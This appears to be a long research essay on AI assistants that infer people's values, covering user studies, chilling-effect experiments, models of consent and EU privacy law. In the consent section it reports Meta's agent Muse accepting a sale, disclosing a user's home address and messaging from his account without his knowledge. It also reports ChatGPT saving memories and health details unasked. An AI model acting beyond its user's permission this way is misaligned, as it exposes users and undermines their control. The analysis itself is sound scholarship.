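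People were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and one compared the experience to reading a journal. Yet 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. People were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, which averaged 1.7, while intrusive inferences they had expected averaged 3.2. One woman was startled when the program inferred that she might be socially isolated. She didn't dispute it, but she hadn't expected the program to conclude this from what she had written.

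People didn't always welcome accurate inferences. They judged 166 inferences accurate but considered 23 of those not useful for the system to know. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Another felt that an inference about legal records and gender identity was a violation, given the political climate.

Wrong inferences caused discomfort too. When one participant pasted a job advertisement into a chat, the program attributed a detail from it to the participant. It treated another participant's single request as a lasting habit, and she wanted to be able to reply that she had asked only once. A program could easily make the same mistake about someone who closes a donation page.

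People also cared who would use the inferences. Their average comfort was 3.75 for the AI company improving its own conversations, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for other companies' tools that act on the user's behalf. So people may accept an inference as accurate, or even enjoy it, without agreeing to every use of it. The law also makes some of these distinctions.

### What a person's agreement proves

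If a program names someone's employer and she confirms it, the program is almost certainly right. Her agreement is weaker evidence when the program says she puts off work because she fears failure, since she may never have thought about it and the statement may be vague enough to fit many people. In Yun and colleagues' test, answers based on randomly chosen values still averaged 3.70 out of 6 for sounding like the participant, and some people gave them middling ratings because they were pleasant and general. Answers written to express the opposite of the participant's values averaged 2.27, so people weren't accepting everything. But the chat-based answers' lead over these opposite answers would have shrunk by more than half if they had been compared with the random ones instead.

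In the tests of GUMs and behaviour latticing, participants read only statements about themselves, so the tests didn't measure how many statements about a stranger they would also have accepted as true of themselves. One participant said that a therapist would have needed several sessions to reach one of the conclusions about her. That conclusion is impressive and may be right, but one example doesn't show how often equally striking conclusions are wrong.

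Explanations can also change the answer they are supposed to justify. After reading the model's argument that he never thought about the subject, the participant who had rated a stable country at 5 replied, "Wait, this one is really true." His agreement doesn't show whether the model had corrected a careless answer or talked him out of a value he held. Yun and colleagues warn about this problem and treat participants' judgments as evidence of how accurate the model seemed. Thirteen of their 20 participants finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

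A person's disagreement is also imperfect evidence, since people can be wrong about their own motives. But it deserves more weight than agreement with a fluent explanation, because someone who disagrees has at least resisted a suggestion.

Researchers could strengthen these tests fairly easily. They could ask people about their values before showing them any inference, as Yun and colleagues did, mix in statements written about someone else, and check whether the inferences predict later choices, as Ellis and Huang did with lotteries. Predicting choices would not distinguish a value from a recurring lapse, however. For that, an assistant would need the kind of evidence that the to-do list supplied, or a conversation with the person at a calmer moment.

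### Who took part

Gumbo's five users knew the researchers directly or through a mutual acquaintance. One said they would never have installed it without knowing and trusting the person who built it. People who would refuse such an assistant don't appear in Gumbo's results, so the trials probably overstate how comfortable the public would be with one. Most of the other participants in these trials were young, well educated or already frequent users of AI.

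Small trials can show that something is possible, but they give poor estimates of how often it happens. One phishing email proved that junk mail can distort a GUM, and one neglected podcast shows that a well-timed suggestion can help. But if none of five users suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Five days is also too short to see whether people come to depend on an assistant's account of them or start living up to it.

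The 2025 trials used language models much less capable than current ones. Current models would probably make fewer factual mistakes and carry out more of their own suggestions. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that inferring values requires assumptions that no amount of behaviour can supply. Current models would still need those assumptions, so they may explain a stalled edit more persuasively without having better evidence for the explanation.

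### Products already in use

ChatGPT's memory is a set of notes about the user that it saves during conversations and uses later. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 of these notes from 80 people who donated their ChatGPT data. ChatGPT had created 96% of the notes without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some indirect ones. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a share of 95% among 7,051 memory updates. OpenAI tells users that they control what ChatGPT remembers, but also states in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

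According to Dash and colleagues, 52% of the notes contained psychological information, such as a person's beliefs, emotions or intentions. They classified the notes with a language model, whose labels agreed well with their own on a sample. Desires and preferences were by far the most common kind, appearing in nearly three-quarters of the psychological notes. In that sense, ChatGPT already keeps a written record of what many of its users want. The notes also included health information about 35% of participants, although OpenAI's stated policy is not to save sensitive details unless the user asks.

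The paper describes 84% of the notes as directly grounded in what users wrote. This figure measures how many of a note's words appear in the user's history, including earlier notes. It falls to 47% if the comparison covers only the message that triggered the note. A note can share the user's words and still be wrong. When one person asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana, which is a reasonable guess, but the person may have been choosing music for a friend's party.

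Wearable devices extend this kind of record to spoken conversation. In September 2026, Apple announced Siri Recap, which summarises conversations near an Apple Watch (Reyes, *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries*, 2026). The feature is still in testing. The watch sends speech to the user's iPhone, which turns it into condensed text and discards the audio. Apple's servers then summarise the text. Apple keeps no recording or full transcript and doesn't identify the speakers.

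A reviewer who let Siri listen to their conversations for several weeks found it less intrusive than Amazon's Bee bracelet or the Plaud NotePin, but also less informative, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026). One summary recorded only that someone had given reassurance that there would be enough food at Thanksgiving. In other summaries, Siri got a health detail wrong from a conversation between the reviewer and their husband, and misidentified the reviewer as the producer of a musical when a friend had been talking about an acquaintance.

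Siri Recap is meant to jog people's memories. Apple doesn't present it as a way to learn their values, and its summaries would be poor evidence of them. An assistant that doesn't identify speakers can't match wishes to the people who expressed them. Summarizing speech also tends to remove hesitation and tone, which, as the ethicist Irina Raicu pointed out to the reviewer, carry much of a conversation's meaning. Keeping them would make the record reveal more about the wearer and everyone within earshot.

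Those other people have usually not consented. The watch shows no light while it listens, and the reviewer found the feature harder to explain to companions than an ordinary recorder. In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, Cox (2026) describes wearing one in a café while typing an article. It summarised a chat with the barista, who did not know it was listening. It also summarised conversations Cox had not consciously heard between the barista and other customers, including their holiday plans and the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived.

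## Experiments on how being watched changes behaviour

The barista didn't know that a smartwatch was listening to the conversation and summarising it, and so had no reason to speak differently. Someone who does know may choose other words or say nothing, which is called a chilling effect. If chilling effects are common, an assistant that learns by watching also changes the behaviour it learns from. Researchers have found these effects, usually small, in several settings, though nearly all their studies concern governments and large companies.

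### How observation could make people hold back

Much recent research uses a 2022 model by the Zurich communication researchers Büchi, Festic and Latzer. *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) describes its steps. First, something makes a person notice dataveillance, the automated and continuous collection and analysis of people's digital traces. It might be a news report about a data scandal or an advertisement that seems to draw on too much information about her. She then feels watched, expects that what she does online could somehow harm her, becomes less willing to do it, and holds back. This can happen even if nobody is watching, because the effect depends on her sense of being watched.

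At the donation page, the woman might notice the assistant's icon, imagine an advertiser learning about her $50 donation, and close the page. But the assistant may not deter her if she has forgotten it, expects no harm from it, or wants to give so much that she ignores it. She may even become more willing to give, because some people respond to a threatened freedom by exercising it, which psychologists call reactance.

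### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents about mass surveillance of the internet, leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor at the US National Security Agency. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney used the disclosures as a natural experiment. The study covered 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords on a US government monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Readers opened these articles 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014.

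Penney fitted one trend line to the monthly views before the disclosures and another to the views after them, then measured the gap between the lines at the time of the disclosures. Views dropped at once by about 995,000, a third of the total for May. Without the article on Hamas, which had huge jumps in views because of two wars in Gaza, the drop was 24%, and the trend changed from a rise of 41,000 views a month to a fall of 26,000. But views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% at the same point, so only 9 or 10 percentage points of the drop were specific to the terrorism articles.

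Even that remainder is disputed. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, points out that the article counts covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all platforms. This gradual shift can't explain a sudden drop, but it could explain part of the decline that followed.

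The most serious criticism came from the Wikimedia Foundation's lawsuit against the NSA, in which Penney was an expert witness for the foundation and the statistician Alan Salzberg was one for the government. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, argued that views had peaked in April and were already falling in May, before the disclosures. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may have caused the peak. Data up to 2018 also showed no long-term decline. Salzberg offered no alternative model, but his objection about timing is strong, because a model that allows for a single break, in June, will tend to show an earlier fall as starting in June.

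Other studies of the same disclosures found smaller or shorter-lived effects. Penney reports that Marthews and Tucker found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms, while Preibusch, who studied Bing searches and use of the privacy browser Tor, found that changes in behaviour "faded quickly". Another group found that searches on DuckDuckGo, a search engine designed to protect privacy, rose from June 2013. Some people may have moved their searches elsewhere, which would look like a loss of interest in Google's records.

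### A six-week experiment in Switzerland

Researchers can separate the effect of surveillance from other events by randomly choosing who is reminded of it. Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, did this with 827 people representative of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Over six weeks, participants received 19 prompts, each with a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. Each time, they had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned dataveillance. For instance, one article reported on abortion bans in US states, while the dataveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps because the data might be used in connection with a ban. Participants thought the study was about online news.

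After each article, they answered questions that measured three kinds of comfort:

| What participants did | Effect of a reminder | What the effect means |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their comfort with sharing an opinion on the topic, from 1 to 5 | −0.17 points | About a sixth of a step on the scale |
| Searched for information on it and pasted a link, or said they weren't comfortable searching | Odds multiplied by 0.87 | A chance of 80% becomes about 78% |
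| Answered a personal question about it, or said they weren't comfortable answering | Odds multiplied by 0.77 | A chance of 90% becomes about 87% |

These effects are small but statistically clear, and they come from comparing the same person's responses at different times. The measures of searching and disclosing also required people to act or decline to act. The effect on opinions varied from person to person, plausibly from a drop of 0.50 to a rise of 0.17, so reminders may have made a few people more comfortable.

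A sense of being watched may not have caused all of this. The reminders raised that sense by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, about a quarter the size of the drop in comfort with sharing opinions. The article about period-tracking apps also describes a specific danger, which could worry readers even if they feel no more watched than before.

Festic and colleagues also compared people who happened to get more reminders with people who got fewer. Those who got more were slightly less comfortable searching, but there was no statistically significant drop in their comfort with sharing opinions or disclosing information. Someone reminded at 80% of the prompts was comfortable searching about 4 percentage points less often than someone reminded at 60%. The researchers conclude that chilling effects are mainly reactions to the immediate situation.

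This comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. Everyone had the same 70% chance of a reminder at each prompt, so most people got about 13 reminders and the number varied little between people. If reminders affected only the moment, being reminded every time instead of never should lower someone's average comfort with sharing opinions by 0.17. The estimated drop was 0.42, with a margin of error of about 0.5 either way, which is consistent with a momentary effect, no effect, or one that builds up. *Temporal Dynamics of Chilling Effects of Dataveillance* (Odermatt, Kappeler and colleagues, 2025) reported preliminary results from the same experiment in which the effect built up over time only for disclosing information.

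### Unanswered questions in Kazakhstan

People have more to fear from speaking freely in an authoritarian state. For *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023, less than two years after the state violently put down mass protests. Before the main questions, some participants read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity. Others read that encryption would keep their answers confidential, and the rest read only standard instructions. Everyone then said whether three politically sensitive things were justified: protesting for political change, helping Russia avoid sanctions, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

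With the standard instructions, about 30% of respondents chose "prefer not to answer" on each question. The surveillance reminder raised this by 3.3 percentage points on average, mostly because of the question about protest. It had no effect on a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week. The survey recorded refusals directly, so this result doesn't rely on people's own accounts of how they behave.

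The reminder had a much larger effect on people who followed foreign media (6.1 points) than on others (0.9 points). Karpa suggests that the first group knows better which opinions are risky, though the others may already have refused so often that a reminder could add little. People who followed foreign media were otherwise more willing to answer, so an observer could lose the most information about the people who would normally reveal the most.

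The assurance of privacy made no measurable difference. Karpa suggests that people react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, but the participants may not have believed the assurance. The makers of an assistant shouldn't expect a sentence about encryption to undo a chilling effect, although a brief notice in a survey is a poor test of what a trusted product could achieve.

Refusals can also skew the remaining answers, making a population appear more supportive of a war even though nobody has changed their mind. Among those who gave an opinion on the invasion, 37% called it justified with the standard instructions and 40% with the surveillance reminder, because the extra refusals came from people who would have called it unjustified. The effect on this question was only marginally significant, so the shift may be due to chance.

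### Whether a strong wish to speak protects people

People with a strong reason to do something might do it even when they are being watched. Daoust-Braun and her co-authors looked for evidence of this in a survey of 898 Swiss internet users. The participants had already taken part in the Zurich experiment, so the survey is not independent evidence. They reported how often they noticed or thought about dataveillance, and how often surveillance deterred them from searching, giving opinions or disclosing information. They also reported how much they felt the need to do these things and how much others expected them to.

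People who noticed dataveillance more also reported holding back more. Each extra point on the six-point scale for noticing it was associated with an increase of 0.14 to 0.20 points on the five-point scale for holding back. People who felt a stronger need to speak or search held back less in general, but the link between noticing dataveillance and holding back was no weaker among them, or among people who felt that others expected them to take part.

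The survey would probably have missed a modest protective effect, because fewer than 8% of participants felt a strong need to share opinions or personal information, and each motive was measured with only one question. The questions about holding back also mentioned surveillance, so people who often think about surveillance may have been more likely to agree with them.

The results only weakly support the idea that people hold back because they expect harm. Expected harm accounted for about 15% of the link between noticing dataveillance and holding back on searches. For opinions and disclosure, it accounted for 7 or 8%, which was not statistically significant. People may avoid saying things under observation out of unease or habit, without a particular consequence in mind. If so, asking the woman at the donation page what she is afraid of might not reveal why she stopped.

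### People who object and carry on

People often say they dislike surveillance but carry on much as before. Penney's *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to a book on chilling effects, cites a 2018 survey of more than 2,200 American social media users. It was conducted a few months after news broke that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from 87 million Facebook profiles. In the survey, 79% were concerned about the privacy of their information on social media, but only 42% said the scandal had changed what they did on Facebook, and 10% said they had deleted or deactivated their accounts. The figures on behaviour are also self-reported. Courts have been sceptical of chilling effects too. In 2013 the US Supreme Court described those of government surveillance as "self-inflicted injuries".

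Not all studies find an effect. In a study that Festic and colleagues summarise, teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection had no significant effect on their behaviour. A comparison of comments on ten public Facebook pages before and after a German law against online hate speech found no sign of self-censorship in their number or tone.

People may mind being watched even if they don't change their behaviour. In *Feeling watched*, Zhang (2026) had 685 people look up the advertising profiles a company had built of them. Those who felt more watched were less likely to play down the harm, but they also tended to be more cynical about whether anything they did would protect their privacy. They more strongly intended to change their advertising settings, though Zhang did not check whether they did. In another survey, younger people said they would not change their habits because they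 depended on their phones.

Continued use does not prove that a person accepts surveillance, because she has few good alternatives. She may not care, may have given up, or may keep meaning to change her settings without doing it. The employees who stayed out of their retirement plan showed how misleading it can be to infer a preference from this kind of behaviour. If she does behave as before, being observed does not make the record of her other choices less accurate.

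### How an observer can mistake its own effect for doubt

A chilling effect means that a record of someone's behaviour shows how they act when watched, which may differ from how they act alone. This could greatly change what we infer from the three closed donation pages. The earlier odds of about 20 to 1 that the woman doesn't want to give assumed that she would close the page 27% of the time if she wanted to give and 73% of the time if she didn't.

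Now suppose that some people always close the page when an assistant is recording it, whether or not they want to give. Everyone else behaves as before. The correct odds that she doesn't want to give then depend on how common such people are:

| Closings in a row | Nobody is put off by the assistant | 3% of people are put off | 20% of people are put off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
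| 3 | 20 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

An assistant that ignores its own effect will always use the first column of odds. After ten evenings it will be practically certain that she doesn't want to give, but if being watched puts off one person in five, the correct odds are close to even. More watching makes the assistant more confident but its evidence less informative, because someone who keeps closing the page is increasingly likely to be one of the people put off by being watched.

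The 3% in the table is close to the average effect in Kazakhstan, but that experiment doesn't show whether the same people would refuse every time. If being watched instead made everyone slightly more likely to close the page on any given evening, the error would be much smaller. A small average effect is therefore reassuring only if it isn't concentrated in a few people. The variation Festic and colleagues found suggests that some people react much more than others.

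The assistant can't correct the error from its own log, because the log covers only evenings when it was running. It would need a count that continues whether or not it is running, such as the number of gifts the charity receives. Penney's study used this kind of count, since Wikipedia tracks page views before and after any news about surveillance.

### Holding back, conforming and performing

When the woman closes the page because of the assistant, she leaves a gap in the record that looks like doubt. Being watched can also prompt actions that end up in the record. Penney argues that chilling effects are mainly a form of conformity, in which people who feel watched do what they think others expect, often without noticing. If so, a different woman might give the $50 because the assistant is there, and it would record generosity that she wouldn't have shown alone. Her private behaviour isn't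 necessarily closer to her values than her public behaviour, since she may think she ought to give and may welcome the pressure.

Performing for an algorithm is different because the person intends to influence what it infers. The music listener who refused her favourite singer's songs was trying to get calmer recommendations, and she had nothing to fear from the service. Someone might likewise open a charity's page several times so that an assistant will stop suggesting luxury holidays. Those clicks are much better evidence of how they want the assistant to treat them than of what they think of that charity. Others click on things at random to hide their real interests, a tactic known as obfuscation.

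An assistant that mistakes how someone acts while watched for her ordinary behaviour may overestimate how much she likes what she clicked on if she was performing, and underestimates how much she wants what she avoided if she was holding back. Reassurance could help someone who is holding back, but it wouldn't help someone who is performing, who needs an easier way to say what she wants.

### Assistants that people choose

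None of the experiments above involved an assistant that people had installed to help them. The main quantitative studies that Festic and colleagues list cover searches, social media, advertising and political speech, but not chatbots or personal assistants. They do mention 2022 interviews about voice assistants in Dutch homes, which dealt with worries about surveillance and possible changes in how people behaved at home.

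Some evidence suggests that people would hold back less with an assistant they had chosen. After the Zurich experiment, 33 participants discussed their results in focus groups. Several thought they had held back less in the study than they did in everyday life, because they trusted the university and had agreed to take part. This is only their impression, but it fits the model, since someone who trusts the observer has less reason to expect harm.

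But an assistant may see far more than a search engine does, and every suggestion can remind her that it is there. One of the five people who let Gumbo watch their screens remained aware of it for all five days. The harm she expects could also be more personal. She may dislike the thought of the assistant bringing up the $50 in front of her sister, even if she doesn't fear the government at all.

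People who choose an assistant are also unlikely to be typical. According to Penney, a 2013 experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people conform, but its participants had chosen whether to accept that exposure. Those who accepted may already have been inclined to follow social norms, in which case the exposure would have changed little. Similarly, the people who would hold back most from an assistant may never install it, so a trial among its users could find a small effect even if the effect on others would be large.

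A better test would switch the assistant off on random days, tell users each morning whether it was on, and compare their behaviour on days with and without it, using something others already record, such as donations. With enough users, the difference would show how much the assistant's presence changes what they do, without the assistant recording anything on the days it was off.

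## Consent to observation and consent to inference

An assistant that tells its user each morning whether it is on lets her decide whether to be observed, but it doesn't tell her what it might conclude. A woman visiting a donation page may be willing to let a program see which pages she opens but not want it to infer that she is short of money or weak-willed. Permission screens usually cover access to data but not the conclusions drawn from it.

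### What a person can agree to in advance

To consent to something, a person needs a rough idea of what it is. The woman can know on Monday that the assistant will log the page, but what it infers from the log depends on what else it has read, what it has learned from other people, and how good its model is. Next year's model may infer more from a log she agreed to this year. Ogbogu argues that even developers may not know what a language model will later be able to infer, so they can't warn users about it.

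An assistant may infer something about a person that she doesn't know herself. If it works out that she puts off giving because she is anxious about money, she may first hear of it from the assistant. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) treats inference as a way of gaining access to a person, alongside observing and monitoring her. It distinguishes weak access, in which a system acquires information about someone, from strong access, in which somebody perceives or understands that information. Some philosophers think that only strong access reduces privacy in itself. But weak access can do harm, for example when an algorithm uses personal information to refuse someone a mortgage and no human ever sees that information.

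A person can consent to an inference without foreseeing the result, provided she knows what is being inferred, who will see it and what it will be used for. A patient who has a blood test doesn't know what it will show, but she does know these three things. If she agreed to a cholesterol test, she has not agreed to a paternity test on the same blood. Permission to log someone's browsing doesn't specify what will be inferred from the logs, who will see it or how it will be used.

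### Six models of consent

Suppose the assistant notices Monday's pause and could infer that the woman wants to give but lacks the will. What she gets to decide depends on the model of consent:

| Model | What she decides |
|---|---|
| One notice at sign-up | Nothing now, because she accepted "personalisation" months ago |
| Permission for each source | Whether the assistant may read her browser |
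| Permission for each purpose | Whether it may use her browsing to help with donations |
| Approval of each inference | Whether it may act on "wants to give but lacks the will" |
| Renewal and withdrawal | Whether it may continue after this month |
| Duty of loyalty | Nothing, but the provider must not use the pause against her |

A single notice takes almost none of a user's time and gives regulators a promise they can hold the company to. It works well enough for a product that does one predictable thing, but few people read it. When the communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network, 74% skipped the privacy policy, and nearly everyone missed a clause that promised the company their first-born child. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) add in *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users’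 Privacy Preferences* that an upfront notice can't cover everything an AI agent does, because its behaviour changes with each task. Users must then either hand over their data or do without the agent.

Permission for each source is easier to understand and to enforce, since an operating system can block a program from reading email. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) recall in *Designing Loyalty* that Apple and Google limited what phone apps could read only after several years, a number of scandals and intervention by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

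Many inferences come from combining sources. A user who approves a list of ten sources has approved only those ten items, but the assistant can combine two or more of them in 1,013 ways. According to Genasci Smith and her co-authors, an agent could infer someone's financial distress, cognitive decline or immigration status from data it gathered for unrelated tasks.

People also misjudge how far a permission extends. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's new agent Muse sell his keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account without his knowledge. Robb had granted an "always allow" permission on a profile that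 included his pickup address, but he had assumed that Muse would check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address. Muse disclosed a fact rather than inferring one, but a user who can misread a permission to share his own address will probably find it harder to judge a permission to draw conclusions about him.

Asking permission for each purpose most closely matches how people react to inferences about themselves. In Monteiro's study, their comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference. This model also fits contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by its setting. But a company can define a purpose as broadly as "helping you live by your values", which would cover almost any inference from almost any data. The woman also has no way to check that a note about her hesitation was used only for its stated purpose.

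Asking her to approve each inference means she doesn't have to foresee it. The assistant could say, "You seem to want to give but keep putting it off. Should I remember that?" She could reply that her child keeps waking up. But the assistant has already drawn the conclusion when it asks, and asking may persuade her that it is true. If the assistant makes 50 inferences a day and she spends ten seconds on each, she also loses over eight minutes a day. Zhang, Ma and their co-authors cite research on "privacy fatigue", in which people worn out by managing their settings stop paying attention to them. She would be more likely to answer carefully if the assistant asked only before it acted on an inference, kept it for long or shared it.

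Zhang and her colleagues would reduce the number of questions by having the agent learn which uses of her information the user would accept, much as the agent in Russell's assistance game learns what a person wants. It would ask her only when it is very unsure or the situation is new. They have not tested the idea on users, and it is circular. Feedback can include implicit signals, such as rewording a question to make it less specific, so the agent would infer her consent from the same sort of behaviour whose meaning is in doubt. It would also have to observe her to learn what she doesn't want observed, and it might mistake continued use for acceptance.

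Consent that expires unless renewed would protect a user who has forgotten that the assistant is running. It would also let her decide again after she has seen what the assistant does with her data. But withdrawing consent is of limited use once an agent has read the data. Ebrahim Bagheri, an information scientist at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card can read the card's entire transaction history in under a second. The user can cut off access later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has seen.

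The companies' own controls have the same limits. Users of OpenAI's "dots", agents that run continuously, can stop them sharing memory with ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete information already shared. Users can ask OpenAI to delete personal information, though their rights depend on where they live. Meta lets Muse users delete their message history and other information. A company can delete its notes about a person much more easily when it stores them separately, as with ChatGPT's memory, than when it has trained a model on them. Ogbogu cites research in which supposedly deleted information left recoverable traces inside a model.

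Withdrawing consent also gets harder over time, because an assistant that has spent two years learning someone's habits is hard to replace, even if she no longer likes what it infers. Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps, but said he would consider reconnecting it and had begun testing a rival.

### A duty of loyalty

The remaining model puts the burden on the provider. Genasci Smith and her co-authors argue that disclosure works only if a consumer has the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if she dislikes the terms. The consumer also can't see which options an agent rejected on her behalf. They would instead require companies that build and run agents to act in users' best interests, as lawyers must for clients.

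Companies would have a duty to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and they could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also need the user's explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions. The duty would fall on the companies because software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages. It would apply only while an agent acts on someone's behalf, and would begin in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare.

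The third part matters most for the woman's pause. A provider could not sell the pause to advertisers as a clue to her income, even if she had clicked "accept" without reading. This would protect her even if she did not foresee the inference, which is a large advantage over every form of consent.

Legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen have objected to similar proposals, arguing that a company can't be loyal to users if its profits depend on exploiting their data. Genasci Smith and her colleagues reply that healthcare and finance already balance duties to patients and clients with duties to shareholders. They concede that users would rarely notice a breach of the duty of loyalty and would usually lose too little to sue, so regulators would have to enforce it.

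A more basic difficulty is that loyalty to someone requires a view of what is good for her. If the woman wants to give on Sunday and keeps her money on Monday, a loyal assistant could help her do either. An assistant that decides she is weak-willed and keeps reminding her to give may be loyal and still paternalistic. Loyalty is therefore much more useful for ruling out exploitation than for deciding which of her choices to support, and it works best together with consent. A provider could limit itself to stated purposes, ask before acting on a sensitive or hard-to-reverse inference, and owe her loyalty in everything else.

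### Inferences in EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. It defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, including to analyse or predict their preferences, interests or behaviour. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* quotes this definition, which plainly fits an assistant that infers a person's values from the pages they close.

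The regulation doesn't always require consent for this. A company may rely on a contract or on its "legitimate interests", in which case the user can object but the company doesn't have to ask first. If it relies on consent, the consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier processing unlawful.

Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these rules also cover data that reveal such things indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian declaration of interests in which a partner's name could disclose someone's sexual orientation. An assistant that infers depression from a user's hesitations therefore needs her explicit consent or another narrow exception. It probably doesn't need either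 to infer that she is stingy, weak-willed or torn between a charity and her sister, because the legal list of sensitive data doesn't include character or motives.

Rights over inferences are also weaker than rights over records. The court held in 2014 that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, but in 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were. On the later, broader reading, the woman could ask to see the assistant's conclusions about her. Correcting them is harder because she can prove that she closed the page on Tuesday but has no document to prove why. The right to move data to another provider covers only what she "provided", which probably includes her log but not the conclusions, so a rival assistant would have to make its inferences from scratch.

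*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, proposes a right that would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that threaten someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and methods are reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards.

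An inference drawn from a pause would have difficulty meeting this test. The laboratory evidence suggests that a single slow response could reflect either indifference or caution, so a company would struggle to show that it reliably indicates weakness of will. For any inference about values, the company would first have to say what counts as a correct answer, which it can't determine from behaviour alone. The proposal would therefore push providers towards asking people what they meant, at least when the stakes are high. A reminder about $50 might not be important enough to qualify. The right is still only a proposal, although existing GDPR principles of fairness and accuracy support parts of it.

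### Emotion recognition and manipulation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Biometric data come from a person's body or behaviour, such as her face or voice. According to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to emotions inferred from keystrokes, so a pause in typing could count. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that inferring emotions from written text doesn't count. The result depends on details that most users would never think about:

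| What a system infers | Evidence | Place | Position under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Typing rhythm | Work | Banned, apart from the exceptions |
| Stress | The wording of emails | Work | Not banned |
| Stress | Typing rhythm | Home | Not banned, but high-risk |
| A plan to resign | Facial expressions in video calls | Work | Unclear |
| Weakness of will | Three closed web pages | Anywhere | Probably not banned |

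It is unclear whether the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work covers inferring that an employee plans to resign, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes intentions but the ban mentions only emotions. The Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering both. The medical exception doesn't extend to general monitoring for stress or burnout, so an employer can't avoid the ban by calling such a system a wellness tool.

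Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* describes a separate ban on AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. An assistant might, for example, learn from her pauses when she is least able to resist and time an appeal for that moment. The ban would probably not apply if she lost $50, because the harm would be too small, but it might well apply if she lost her savings. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that each case needs its own assessment and that the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

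Practices that fall outside these bans may still break the GDPR. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, not as a special category, and still found that the bank had broken several of the regulation's main principles.

### What the digital omnibus changes

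The EU is revising these rules through two packages, both called the "digital omnibus". The one on AI is already law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it postpones many duties for high-risk systems, adds new prohibited practices and gives companies more room to process personal data when checking for bias. The original bans have applied since February 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. But the rules for high-risk uses such as emotion recognition at home now start only in December 2027.

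The EU's data protection package is still under negotiation. National governments agreed on their position in October 2026 and rejected a narrower definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). That definition could have put some logs of behaviour outside the GDPR. The governments would let companies train AI on personal data under "legitimate interests", with a right to object (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). A provider could then perhaps train on a user's hesitations unless she thought to object.

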